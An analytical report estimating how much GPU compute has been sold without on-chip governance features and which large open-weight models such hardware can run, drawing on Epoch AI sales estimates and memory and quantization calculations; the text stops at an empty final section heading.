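# GPUs already sold without governance features: how many there are and how long they can run strong AI models

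## What makes a GPU ungoverned, and what it means to run a strong model

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the design also suits neural networks, which run mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Datacenter GPUs, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, go into servers, while consumer GPUs, such as its GeForce RTX series, go into personal computers, mainly for games. Both kinds can run language models, the programs behind chatbots.

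Researchers and legislators have proposed building controls into these chips. A governance feature is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) that lets someone other than the user verify or restrict how the chip is used. Most of the proposals concern chips that don't exist yet. The installed base, meaning all the units sold and still working, is large and has no such restrictions. How long those chips will matter depends on how many there are, how fast they wear out or go out of use, and what they can run. The answers depend on what counts as an "ungoverned" GPU and a "strong" model.

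### How a GPU runs a language model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training, which sets their values, is very expensive. Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less. The model processes text as tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. To write a reply, the GPU passes the tokens so far through the model's layers of parameters and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

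A GPU's memory capacity limits which models it can run well on its own, because the parameters need to fit in that memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 28 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 56 gigabytes (GB). Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the same model takes 28 GB at 8 bits and 14 GB at 4 bits, but the numbers become less precise and the model's quality drops somewhat. The GPU also needs working memory for the conversation so far, and needs more as the conversation gets longer. An owner can split a model that is too large across several GPUs, or keep part of it in the computer's main memory, but the model then runs more slowly because the connections are much slower than the GPU's own memory.

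How fast a GPU runs a model depends on the stage. In the prefill stage, the GPU processes the whole prompt together, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory for many tokens. In the decode stage, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to read the parameters again while doing little arithmetic with them. The maximum decode speed for one user is therefore roughly the memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads its memory) divided by the size of the model. A card that reads 1.4 terabytes per second can read a 14 GB model 100 times a second, so it writes at most about 100 tokens a second. Servers get more tokens from the same chip by answering many users at once, since they can use each pass through memory for all of them. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need less bandwidth, but they still need enough memory to hold all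 their parameters.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an A100 and slowed parts of it one at a time. Cutting the memory clock, and therefore bandwidth, to one eighth of its normal rate reduced decode performance by 68%. The loss would have been 87.5% if bandwidth were the only limit, so bandwidth was the main limit but not the only one. Delays in the shared cache, a small, fast store between the memory and the processing cores, reduced decode performance by up to 80% and had almost no effect on prefill. These figures come from a simulator and from selected calculations, but the pattern fits the reasoning above.

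This concerns owners of older GPUs only because some strong models are available outside their developers' servers. Anybody can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group, searched the published weights of six Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for numerical traces of the chips that had trained them. The developers had no part in that analysis and could not have prevented it. They also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so attention turns to the chips that would run them.

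### From no control to an active restriction

The best-developed idea for an on-chip restriction is a licence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module on the chip that ties its operation to a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "offline licensing" for chips that perform operations only while they hold a licence.

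*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a licensing design by the researcher James Petrie. Small security blocks sit at many points on the chip, and each controls a piece of essential logic. To request a licence, a block generates a random number, and the licensing authority issues a licence with a cryptographic signature. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in the silicon. Each request uses a new random number, so an old licence can't be reused. A valid licence adds to a usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its logic and the chip produces faults. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The survey also describes a less severe scheme from the research organisation RAND, which would slow a GPU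 without a current licence to 1% of its normal speed.

These licences cover the chip as a whole. To refuse a particular language model, the chip would also have to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights file before loading it and compare the fingerprint with a list. A list of forbidden models would be easy to evade, because changing a single parameter or quantizing the model changes the fingerprint. A list of permitted models would be harder to evade, but it would block every model that nobody had submitted for approval, including one a student had just trained. A restriction on models is therefore harder to build and more intrusive than a restriction on chips.

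GPUs vary in how close they are to having governance features. Some have none, so they run whatever code the driver passes to them, and an outsider can't use the hardware to govern them.

Other GPUs, of which the H100 is the standard example, contain security hardware that could later be used for governance. According to Ansari, the H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation, which lets it produce a signed report on its own state for someone else to check. It also has counters for arithmetic operations and memory accesses. These features are meant to protect customers' data and help engineers find faults, and no authority uses them to decide what the owner may compute. CNAS judges that much of the functionality for on-chip governance is already widely used, but that commercial versions would not withstand a well-resourced attacker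 with physical access to the chip. It envisages only limited mechanisms for consumer GPUs, and only if governments come to control exports of those GPUs.

An active restriction is one that operates now, whether or not the owner agrees. Nvidia has shipped at least one on consumer cards, the "Lite Hash Rate" graphics cards it sold during the cryptocurrency boom, which slowed down when used for mining. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* explains that their firmware accepted only drivers with the right cryptographic signature. This shows that a vendor can single out a type of work on a mass-market card, though telling one language model from another would be much harder.

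A GPU is governed only if it has an active feature that could stop it from running a given model. A card with dormant security hardware is ungoverned today, just like a card with no such hardware. The difference matters only for whether the card could be retrofitted, for instance by a firmware update.

On this test, no GPU on sale in early December 2026 appears to restrict which language models its owner may run. The closest thing to an exception was the RTX 5090D, a version of Nvidia's top consumer card for the Chinese market. Nvidia cut its rated AI speed by 29%, from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. A user of the Chinese forum Chiphell also reported that the driver seemed to lock the card's performance, with a three-second limit, once it detected AI inference. If he was right, the limiter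 reacted to AI work in general, regardless of the model. The card has largely left the market. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that new US export restrictions had halted its sale.

For datacenter GPUs, the nearest candidate is Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia service that monitors GPUs through software the customer installs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that Nvidia would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use the service, so that the chips' location and identity could be verified. It was monitoring more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs at that point. This is governance of a kind, since an outside party can check something about the chip, but it doesn't restrict which models the chip runs. The software is read-only,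 and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's new GPU fleet intelligence platform* lists attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia can't switch off a GPU through the service, so even one found in China would keep working. The Chip Security Act would not change this, because the text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, only asks for a way to verify whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Congress had not yet passed the Act when Eastland reported, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that it was likely to be added to the annual defence bill.

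NVIDIA states that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors, but it has a commercial reason to say so, and its statement covers only its own products. The better evidence that ordinary GPUs don't block particular models is that their owners load new and modified open-weight models all the time and would soon notice if some failed to run. Ansari also places hardware off-switches among mechanisms that still need research and lack working prototypes, which suggests that GPUs already sold don't have them. NVIDIA's terms of service do restrict some uses, but they didn't prevent the chips from running in a case that O'Gara and colleagues mention, where customers breached the terms by wiring large numbers of gaming GPUs together to train AI.

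### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

The usual unit for adding up GPUs as different as gaming cards and server accelerators is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which measures a chip's arithmetic speed relative to one Nvidia H100. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it from each chip's maximum specified speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip with half the H100's figure counts as 0.5 H100e.

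The H100e calculation leaves out memory, so two cards with the same rating can differ in which models they can run and how fast. According to leaks reported in SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*, the RTX 5090D's successor, the RTX 5090D V2, has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a bandwidth of 1.34 terabytes per second instead of 1.79, with nothing else apparently changed. If the leaks are right, the two cards have the same H100e rating. Yet at 8 bits per parameter, the 28-billion-parameter model from the example above fits only on the 32 GB card, with a little room to spare. At 4 bits it fits on both, but its maximum speed is a quarter lower on the V2. Few buyers may ever see a V2, since Chinese customs has reportedly refused it import permits, according to Digital Citizen's *China reportedly blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2*.

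Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate and work best for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. They can mislead when applied to running a finished model. A total in H100e is a reasonable measure of how much arithmetic the ungoverned stock could do, but a poor guide to which models its individual cards can hold.

### Strong by which standard, and how much is left

A model can be "strong" in two senses. It can be a frontier-class open model, meaning one of the strongest open-weight models available at the date in question, a standard that rises as better models are released. Or it can reach a fixed capability level, such as the performance of the best open model of December 2026.

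A card can fall behind by the first standard while improving by the second. Suppose, using invented figures, that in December 2026 the best model that fits on a 24 GB card performs as well as the best open model of a year earlier. By December 2030 the lag has doubled, so the card can only match the best open model of December 2028. It is further behind the frontier, but it can now run a more capable model than it could in 2026, because open models improved between December 2025 and December 2028. The hardware is the same, but developers have learned to get more capability out of the same number of bytes through better training methods and better quantization. Ansari counts such gains in algorithmic efficiency among the principal threats to any policy that works by controlling compute. How fast these gains reach small cards, and whether memory limits them, still has to be measured.

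The appropriate standard depends on the worry. If the worry is that a rival will keep pace with the best systems, the standard is the frontier. A fixed level is more appropriate for a particular dangerous ability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, because that ability remains dangerous even when better models appear.

After a new rule takes effect, progress can be measured by the governed share or the residual stock. The governed share is the fraction of capable compute that has the governance feature, and the residual stock is the absolute amount of ungoverned compute still working. Suppose that 10 million H100e of ungoverned compute are in use when a requirement takes effect, that none of it ever fails, and that manufacturers then sell 90 million H100e with the feature. The governed share reaches 90%, but the residual stock is still 10 million H100e. If instead half the old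 stock fails and manufacturers sell only 5 million H100e with the feature, the governed share is only 50%, but the residual stock has fallen to 5 million H100e. A government that wants most of the world's AI work to happen on governed chips would prefer the first outcome. If the harm it fears takes only a few thousand ungoverned GPUs, both outcomes leave more than enough of them, and the governed share is almost useless for judging the risk.

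Both quantities also depend on which chips count as capable, which depends on the meaning of "strong". Under the frontier standard, old cards drop out of the count as models outgrow them, which raises the governed share and shrinks the capable residual stock even if no card breaks down. Under a fixed standard, cards that were too small in 2026 can enter the count later, so the capable part of the ungoverned stock could keep growing for some years after production of ungoverned GPUs ends.

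## Sales records: how many capable GPUs exist

No chip company publishes a full count of the AI chips it has sold, so estimates of the installed base rely on revenue, prices and occasional remarks by executives. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of datacenter chips first published in January 2026 and updated several times since. It leaves out consumer cards, which need a separate and much rougher estimate.

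### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power and reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing that revenue by the price of a chip. This requires knowing how much revenue came from each type of chip and what customers paid per chip, neither of which Nvidia regularly publishes.

The calculation starts with revenue from Nvidia's Data Center division, which excludes gaming cards. Some of that revenue comes from cables and switches, so Epoch AI keeps only the part Nvidia labels "Compute", which has made up 80% to 85% of the total in recent years. It also subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services. Nvidia's quarterly figures, added up by financial year, grew about tenfold between the first and last periods below, although the last covers only nine months.

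| Period | Data Center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Epoch AI then splits each quarter's revenue among chip types, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives said when they presented the results. The A100 dominated until late 2022. The H100 and H200, both from the Hopper generation, brought in about 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024. Their successor, Blackwell, accounted for about a third of Data Center revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. The H20, a slower Hopper chip for the Chinese market, brought in about 13% of the revenue from February 2024 until the US government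 banned its export in April 2025.

The prices come from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100, $22,000 to $35,000 for an H100 or H200 depending on the year, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip. The later B300 costs perhaps 10% to 20% more. The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so its revenue per GPU includes the price of other parts.

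For example, in the January 2026 version of the database, Epoch AI lists 215,200 A100s for the third quarter of 2022, with a 90% interval of about 166,000 to 279,000. At $12,000 each, they account for $2.6 billion of revenue. An A100 does about 0.315 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the quarter's A100s come to roughly 68,000 H100e.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed figures that can be used to check the method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The Blackwell figure counts each of the two pieces of silicon in a package as a GPU, so it equals 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. For the same period, Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Its total of 6.84 million is 2% below Huang's adjusted total of 7 million, but its Blackwell estimate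 is about 15% too low. Epoch AI may have attributed too much revenue to Hopper or assumed Blackwell prices that were slightly too high. Since one Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e, the shortfall of 460,000 Blackwell GPUs would amount to more than 1 million H100e.

The match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems. Huang said that the 4 million Hopper GPUs had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's revenue split gives Hopper about $126 billion, which at that price would mean 5 million GPUs, a difference too large to be rounding. According to its list of changes, Epoch AI raised its price assumptions partly to bring its count closer to Huang's, so the Hopper estimate was partly fitted to the figure used to test it. The Blackwell comparison is more independent, so an error of around 15% for a single generation is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

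### Chips from other designers

Other companies disclose less, and the evidence varies by company. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI infers from Broadcom's reported AI revenue that Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. Converting that spending into a number of chips requires a price per TPU, but few prices are public. Epoch AI therefore estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin, which gives a median price of about $12,000 for the seventh generation.

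For Amazon, the best evidence is the company's statement in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates to get about 450,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was 200,000, but it may have covered only chips made entirely within China. A US requirement for governance features wouldn't automatically apply to Huawei's chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain.

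New evidence can change these estimates substantially. Before Amazon's statement, Epoch AI had estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which was nearly 80% too high. In January 2026, Epoch AI also raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36%, after experts advised that Google had moved to newer generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs hardly changed.

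### Twenty million chips, twenty million H100e

When the database first appeared, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. An extra quarter of sales probably explains much of the difference, because the later estimate for the end of September 2025 is about 16 million.

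Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the number of chips from the five largest designers at about 20 million as well, up to the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia had sold about half of those chips, but they provided over 66% of the computing power. Nvidia's 10 million chips therefore average 1.3 H100e each, and the other 10 million average about 0.7.

The newest generation made up most of Nvidia's share at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GPUs in B200-based systems and 1.5 million in B300-based systems at that date. At about 2.5 H100e each, they total 8.5 million H100e, compared with roughly 4.3 million for the H100 and H200. The A100s and the slower chips for China add little. A generation that had been shipping for about a year therefore provided more than 40% of the world's datacenter AI arithmetic capacity.

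These Epoch AI publications give no range for the 20 million figure. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's database run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. Applied to the total, that would give 13 million to 30 million H100e. The true uncertainty should be smaller, because errors for different chips partly cancel out and the Nvidia figures, which make up the largest share of the total, are also the best supported.

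The total has grown quickly, though less quickly than Epoch AI's early figures suggested. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's January findings, gives growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In 2023, the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s, and the computing power sold each quarter grew at roughly six times a year, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown at about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page (October 2026). There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

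The newer growth rate of 2.5 times a year gives a rough estimate of total sales by autumn 2026. Based on the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, the five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. At that growth rate, shipments rise about 26% each quarter. The first three quarters of 2026 would have added 5.7, 7.1 and 8.9 million H100e, bringing the total sold by the end of September to about 42 million.

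Epoch AI's AI chips page separately reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If that year ended in September 2026, the 16 million H100e of September 2025 would also have grown to about 42 million. The growth rate matters little over such a short time, since growth of 2 or 3 times a year would give 39 million or 44 million. The starting level matters more, because an error of 1.5 times in either direction would put the total anywhere from 28 million to 63 million.

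Because sales are growing so fast, most of the computing power sold so far is recent. If sales grow steadily at 2.5 times a year, 60% of all the computing power sold dates from the latest twelve months, and 84% from the latest two years. Newer chips have an even larger share of the capacity to run models, because their memory and the links between them have improved along with their arithmetic. Epoch AI used an index that takes these improvements into account and found that the capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit arithmetic alone.

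### What the datacenter count leaves out

The database begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Nvidia had been shipping the A100 since June 2020, so about six quarters of A100 sales are missing. Even if Nvidia had sold as many in each of those quarters as in the third quarter of 2022, the gap would be only 1.3 million chips, or about 400,000 H100e, which is 2% of the total at the end of 2025. The omission hardly affects estimates of the world's computing power, but it matters more for counts of individual GPUs that could run an unrestricted model.

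The database also omits smaller product lines. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably much slower than an H100. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 but probably fell short. The database counts Nvidia's L40, a cheaper datacenter GPU, as zero because little is known about its sales, although one analyst expected it to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. Epoch AI thinks the designers it doesn't cover account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

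Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or that their owners have retired, which makes its count too high. It argues that this makes little difference while sales are growing so fast, and it assumes that chips typically last three to six years.

Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips are installed one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. But chips that have been sold and not yet installed still count toward the installed base.

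The totals also include chips that aren't GPUs. Nvidia and AMD, the two main sellers of datacenter GPUs, supplied about 70% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Most of the rest came from Google and Amazon, which built their chips mainly for their own datacenters. These chips are unlikely to be resold the way a server full of H100s might be, though Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers.

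### Who owns the datacenter chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five American companies known as hyperscalers, own most of the datacenter stock. They held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's total. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia.

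Nvidia doesn't say how much each customer buys, so these shares are estimates as well. The company has repeatedly said that about half of its Data Center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' figures, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%. The combined share is more certain than the individual ones. Oracle's is the least certain because Epoch AI found only one analyst estimate of its purchases, from 2024.

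OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind was using 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 615,000. Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were running, assuming chips took one quarter to install. Most AI chips were therefore doing something other than developing or running these five developers' models, such as choosing advertisements and posts for social media or running open-weight models.

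Because ownership is so concentrated, a government could reach most of the datacenter stock through a few companies, even if the chips had no governance features. The other owners, who include smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms, are harder to identify, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them. If the five hyperscalers held 71% of 20 million H100e, these other owners held about 5.8 million, more than three times what OpenAI was using.

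Location also matters, because a national rule mainly binds owners within the country's reach. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The range is far wider than usual for sales estimates because smugglers' sales are not publicly reported.

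### Estimating the number of large consumer cards

Epoch AI excludes gaming cards because datacenter sales have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years. That simplification is reasonable for estimating the computing power available to large AI projects, but it is less suitable here because consumer cards can run open-weight models and can be kept in many more places. Revenue also understates their computing power, since gamers pay far less per unit of it than datacenters do.

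The usual records of the consumer market don't directly count the cards that can run strong AI models. The market analysis firm Jon Peddie Research tracks quarterly shipments of graphics cards, but a total for all cards doesn't show how many have enough memory for a strong model. The Steam Hardware Survey, run by the game distributor Valve, lists each card type's share among the computers of players who agree to take part. Estimating the number of cards requires multiplying that share by the number of gaming computers. If there were 100 million of them, a card with a 1% share would be in 1 million computers.

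A survey of gamers is a poor guide to cards bought for AI work. Computers that researchers, small companies or rental services use only to run models don't need Steam, so the survey misses their cards. It would also miss clusters of gaming GPUs in datacenters. The undercount is probably largest for the cards with the most memory, because those attract the most AI buyers. The survey does usefully include cards that have never run a language model but could, which are also part of the capable stock.

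A rough estimate can instead be made by converting revenue to units, as for datacenter chips. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's Data Center revenue was $115.3 billion, about 88% of the company's total. The remaining 12%, about $15.7 billion, came from gaming, professional graphics and cars. If gaming accounted for three quarters of that, it brought in nearly $12 billion. To allow for somewhat lower sales in earlier years, suppose gaming revenue averaged $11 billion a year from 2021 to 2025, or $55 billion in all.

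Nvidia doesn't publish gaming revenue by card, so the next step rests on assumptions. Most of the revenue comes from laptops and from cards with less than 16 GB of memory. The assumed shares of the $55 billion are 10% for desktop cards with 16 GB, 6% for cards with 24 GB, such as the RTX 4090, and 2% for the 32 GB RTX 5090, which went on sale only in 2025. Nvidia mostly sells chips to the companies that build the cards, so it receives less than the shop price. Its assumed revenue per card is $500, $1,000 and $1,400, respectively. The table's last column shows half and double each result, because either the revenue share or the price could easily be far off.

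| Memory | Assumed revenue | Assumed receipts per card | Cards sold, 2021 to 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | $5.5 billion | $500 | 11 million | 5.5 to 22 million |
| 24 GB | $3.3 billion | $1,000 | 3.3 million | 1.7 to 6.6 million |
| 32 GB | $1.1 billion | $1,400 | 0.8 million | 0.4 to 1.6 million |

The result is about 15 million cards sold, with a range of 7.5 million to 30 million, including cards that have since failed. It excludes AMD's gaming cards with 16 GB or more and Nvidia's professional graphics cards, some of which have more memory than any gaming card. Including either group would raise the total. Epoch AI's database also omits the professional cards. The figures are good enough to show whether the consumer stock is large or negligible compared with the datacenter stock, but not to track yearly changes.

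### The two stocks compared

The first step in the comparison is to convert the consumer cards into H100e. The RTX 5090's advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second refers to 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its calculations. Each condition doubles the figure, so the card's ordinary 8-bit speed is a quarter of the advertised one, or 838 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 1,979 trillion for the H100, so an RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 H100e. Older and cheaper cards are slower. If the 24 GB cards average 0.25 H100e and the 16 GB cards 0.17, the whole consumer stock comes to about 3 million H100e. Uncertainty in the number of cards alone gives a range of 1.5 million to 6 million.

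The consumer stock is equal to about 15% of the 20 million H100e of datacenter chips sold by the end of 2025, with a range of 7% to 30%. That would make it similar in size to a hyperscaler's holdings. Epoch AI puts Meta's at 2.3 million H100e and Google's at roughly 5 million. The percentage has probably fallen since, because datacenter sales have grown so fast. If the consumer stock grew by a quarter between the end of 2025 and September 2026 while the datacenter stock reached 42 million H100e, the consumer stock would now be equal to about 9% of the datacenter stock.

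Total memory is the number of GPUs multiplied by the memory in each. Among datacenter chips, this is hardest to calculate for the Hopper generation, because Nvidia combines sales of the H100, which has 80 GB, and the H200, which has 141 GB. Epoch AI has the same problem when estimating the total memory bandwidth sold, so it models a gradual switch from the H100 to the H200. Assuming a simple average of 100 GB, the 4.3 million Hopper GPUs hold 430 million GB. The Blackwell GPUs, at about 190 GB for a B200 and 290 GB for a B300, hold another 800 million GB, for a total of about 1.2 billion GB across both generations.

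The consumer cards in the table have about 280 million GB of memory in total, with a range of 140 million to 560 million. The central estimate is 23% of the memory in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. The cards' computing power is also 23% of the total for those chips, which is about 12.8 million H100e. Including all other datacenter chips would lower both percentages.

The two ratios match because gaming cards, despite their reputation for being short of memory, have about as much relative to their arithmetic as datacenter chips do. An RTX 5090 has 76 GB per H100e, and an H100 has 80 GB. But the consumer memory is divided into pieces of 16 to 32 GB in millions of separate computers. A model that needs 60 GB fits on a single H100, but running it on gaming cards means splitting it across at least two RTX 5090s or four 16 GB cards.

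## Performance measurements: which models older GPUs can run

A GPU's memory capacity and bandwidth are fixed. The largest open-weight models keep growing, which makes them harder to fit on old hardware, but models small enough for a single card keep improving. How much of the ungoverned stock can run a strong model, now and in a few years, depends on how fast each trend moves.

### What a trillion parameters need

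A model's weights take up (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) bytes. 4-bit files are slightly larger than this because they also store scaling factors. Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes per parameter as a typical figure instead of 0.5, and allows about 2 GB per card for overhead. A model also needs working memory for the conversation, mostly to cache intermediate results for each token so that the GPU doesn't have to calculate them again.

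Mistral Large 4 is an example of a large current model. The French company Mistral AI released its weights on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. It has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 52 billion are active for each token. Mistral AI claims that the model has the highest score among Western open-weight models on a widely used index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, though Chinese models rank higher.

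At 4 bits, the weights take 500 GB by the formula, or about 540 GB in a typical file. A server with eight 80 GB A100s, which Nvidia has sold since about 2020, has 640 GB of memory. After the weights and overhead, about 84 GB is left for conversations.

The model's fit on A100s is a calculation, but evidence from its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, supports it. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, so its weights take about 675 GB at 8 bits and 365 GB at 4 bits. Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB in total, too little for the 8-bit version. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists a single server of H200s or B200s for the 8-bit version and a single server of A100s or H100s for the 4-bit version.

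Gaming cards are much less convenient. Mistral Large 4's weights alone would fill 23 cards with 24 GB of memory each, and overhead raises the minimum to about 25. Few computers hold more than a handful of cards, so the owner would have to connect several machines.

The strongest open model is larger still. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a ranking of 3 December 2026 by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who compares open and closed models on a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. The leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and that the download is about 1.56 terabytes.

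That download needs three servers of A100s or H100s, which have 1,920 GB of memory in total. CafeF reports that about eight Nvidia datacenter cards are enough, but each would have to hold 195 GB of weights plus working memory. Eight B300s could do this, but eight B200s, with about 190 GB each, would fall just short.

### What quantization costs

Kimi K3.1 Pro's download averages 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot AI evidently distributes the model already quantized. Owners can run that file with no loss of quality compared with the released model. For models released at 16 bits, the developer or someone else has to make a compressed version, which loses some quality.

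At 4 bits, the loss in quality seems to be small for most uses. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, the page for the 4-bit version of that model, reports a minor loss on image tests when it runs on B200s. It also warns that performance drops on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens and recommends the 8-bit weights for those. Eight A100s can't hold the 8-bit weights, so they can run the model but may give worse results on long documents.

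Owners can load models that seem far too big for their hardware if the models are compressed below 4 bits per parameter. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, lists several versions of the largest model in the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3.8 family in its guide *Qwen3.8*. That model has 2.4 trillion parameters.

| Version of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 | Size | Average bits per parameter | Fits on eight 80 GB GPUs |
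|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 4.9 TB | 16 | No |
| 8-bit | 2.6 TB | 8.7 | No |
| 2-bit | 657 GB | 2.2 | No, by 17 GB |
| Standard 1-bit | 508 GB | 1.7 | Yes |
| Smallest 1-bit | 397 GB | 1.3 | Yes |

Epoch AI warns that such extreme quantization tends to reduce output quality significantly. A very large model compressed this heavily may therefore do no better than a smaller model at 4 bits, and a server that can load it can't necessarily do frontier-class work. Compression methods are improving, however. Unsloth claims that a new method introduced in August 2026 made its versions of a smaller Qwen3.8 model 10% more accurate at the same size, though the company is describing its own product.

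### Speed limits and measured speeds

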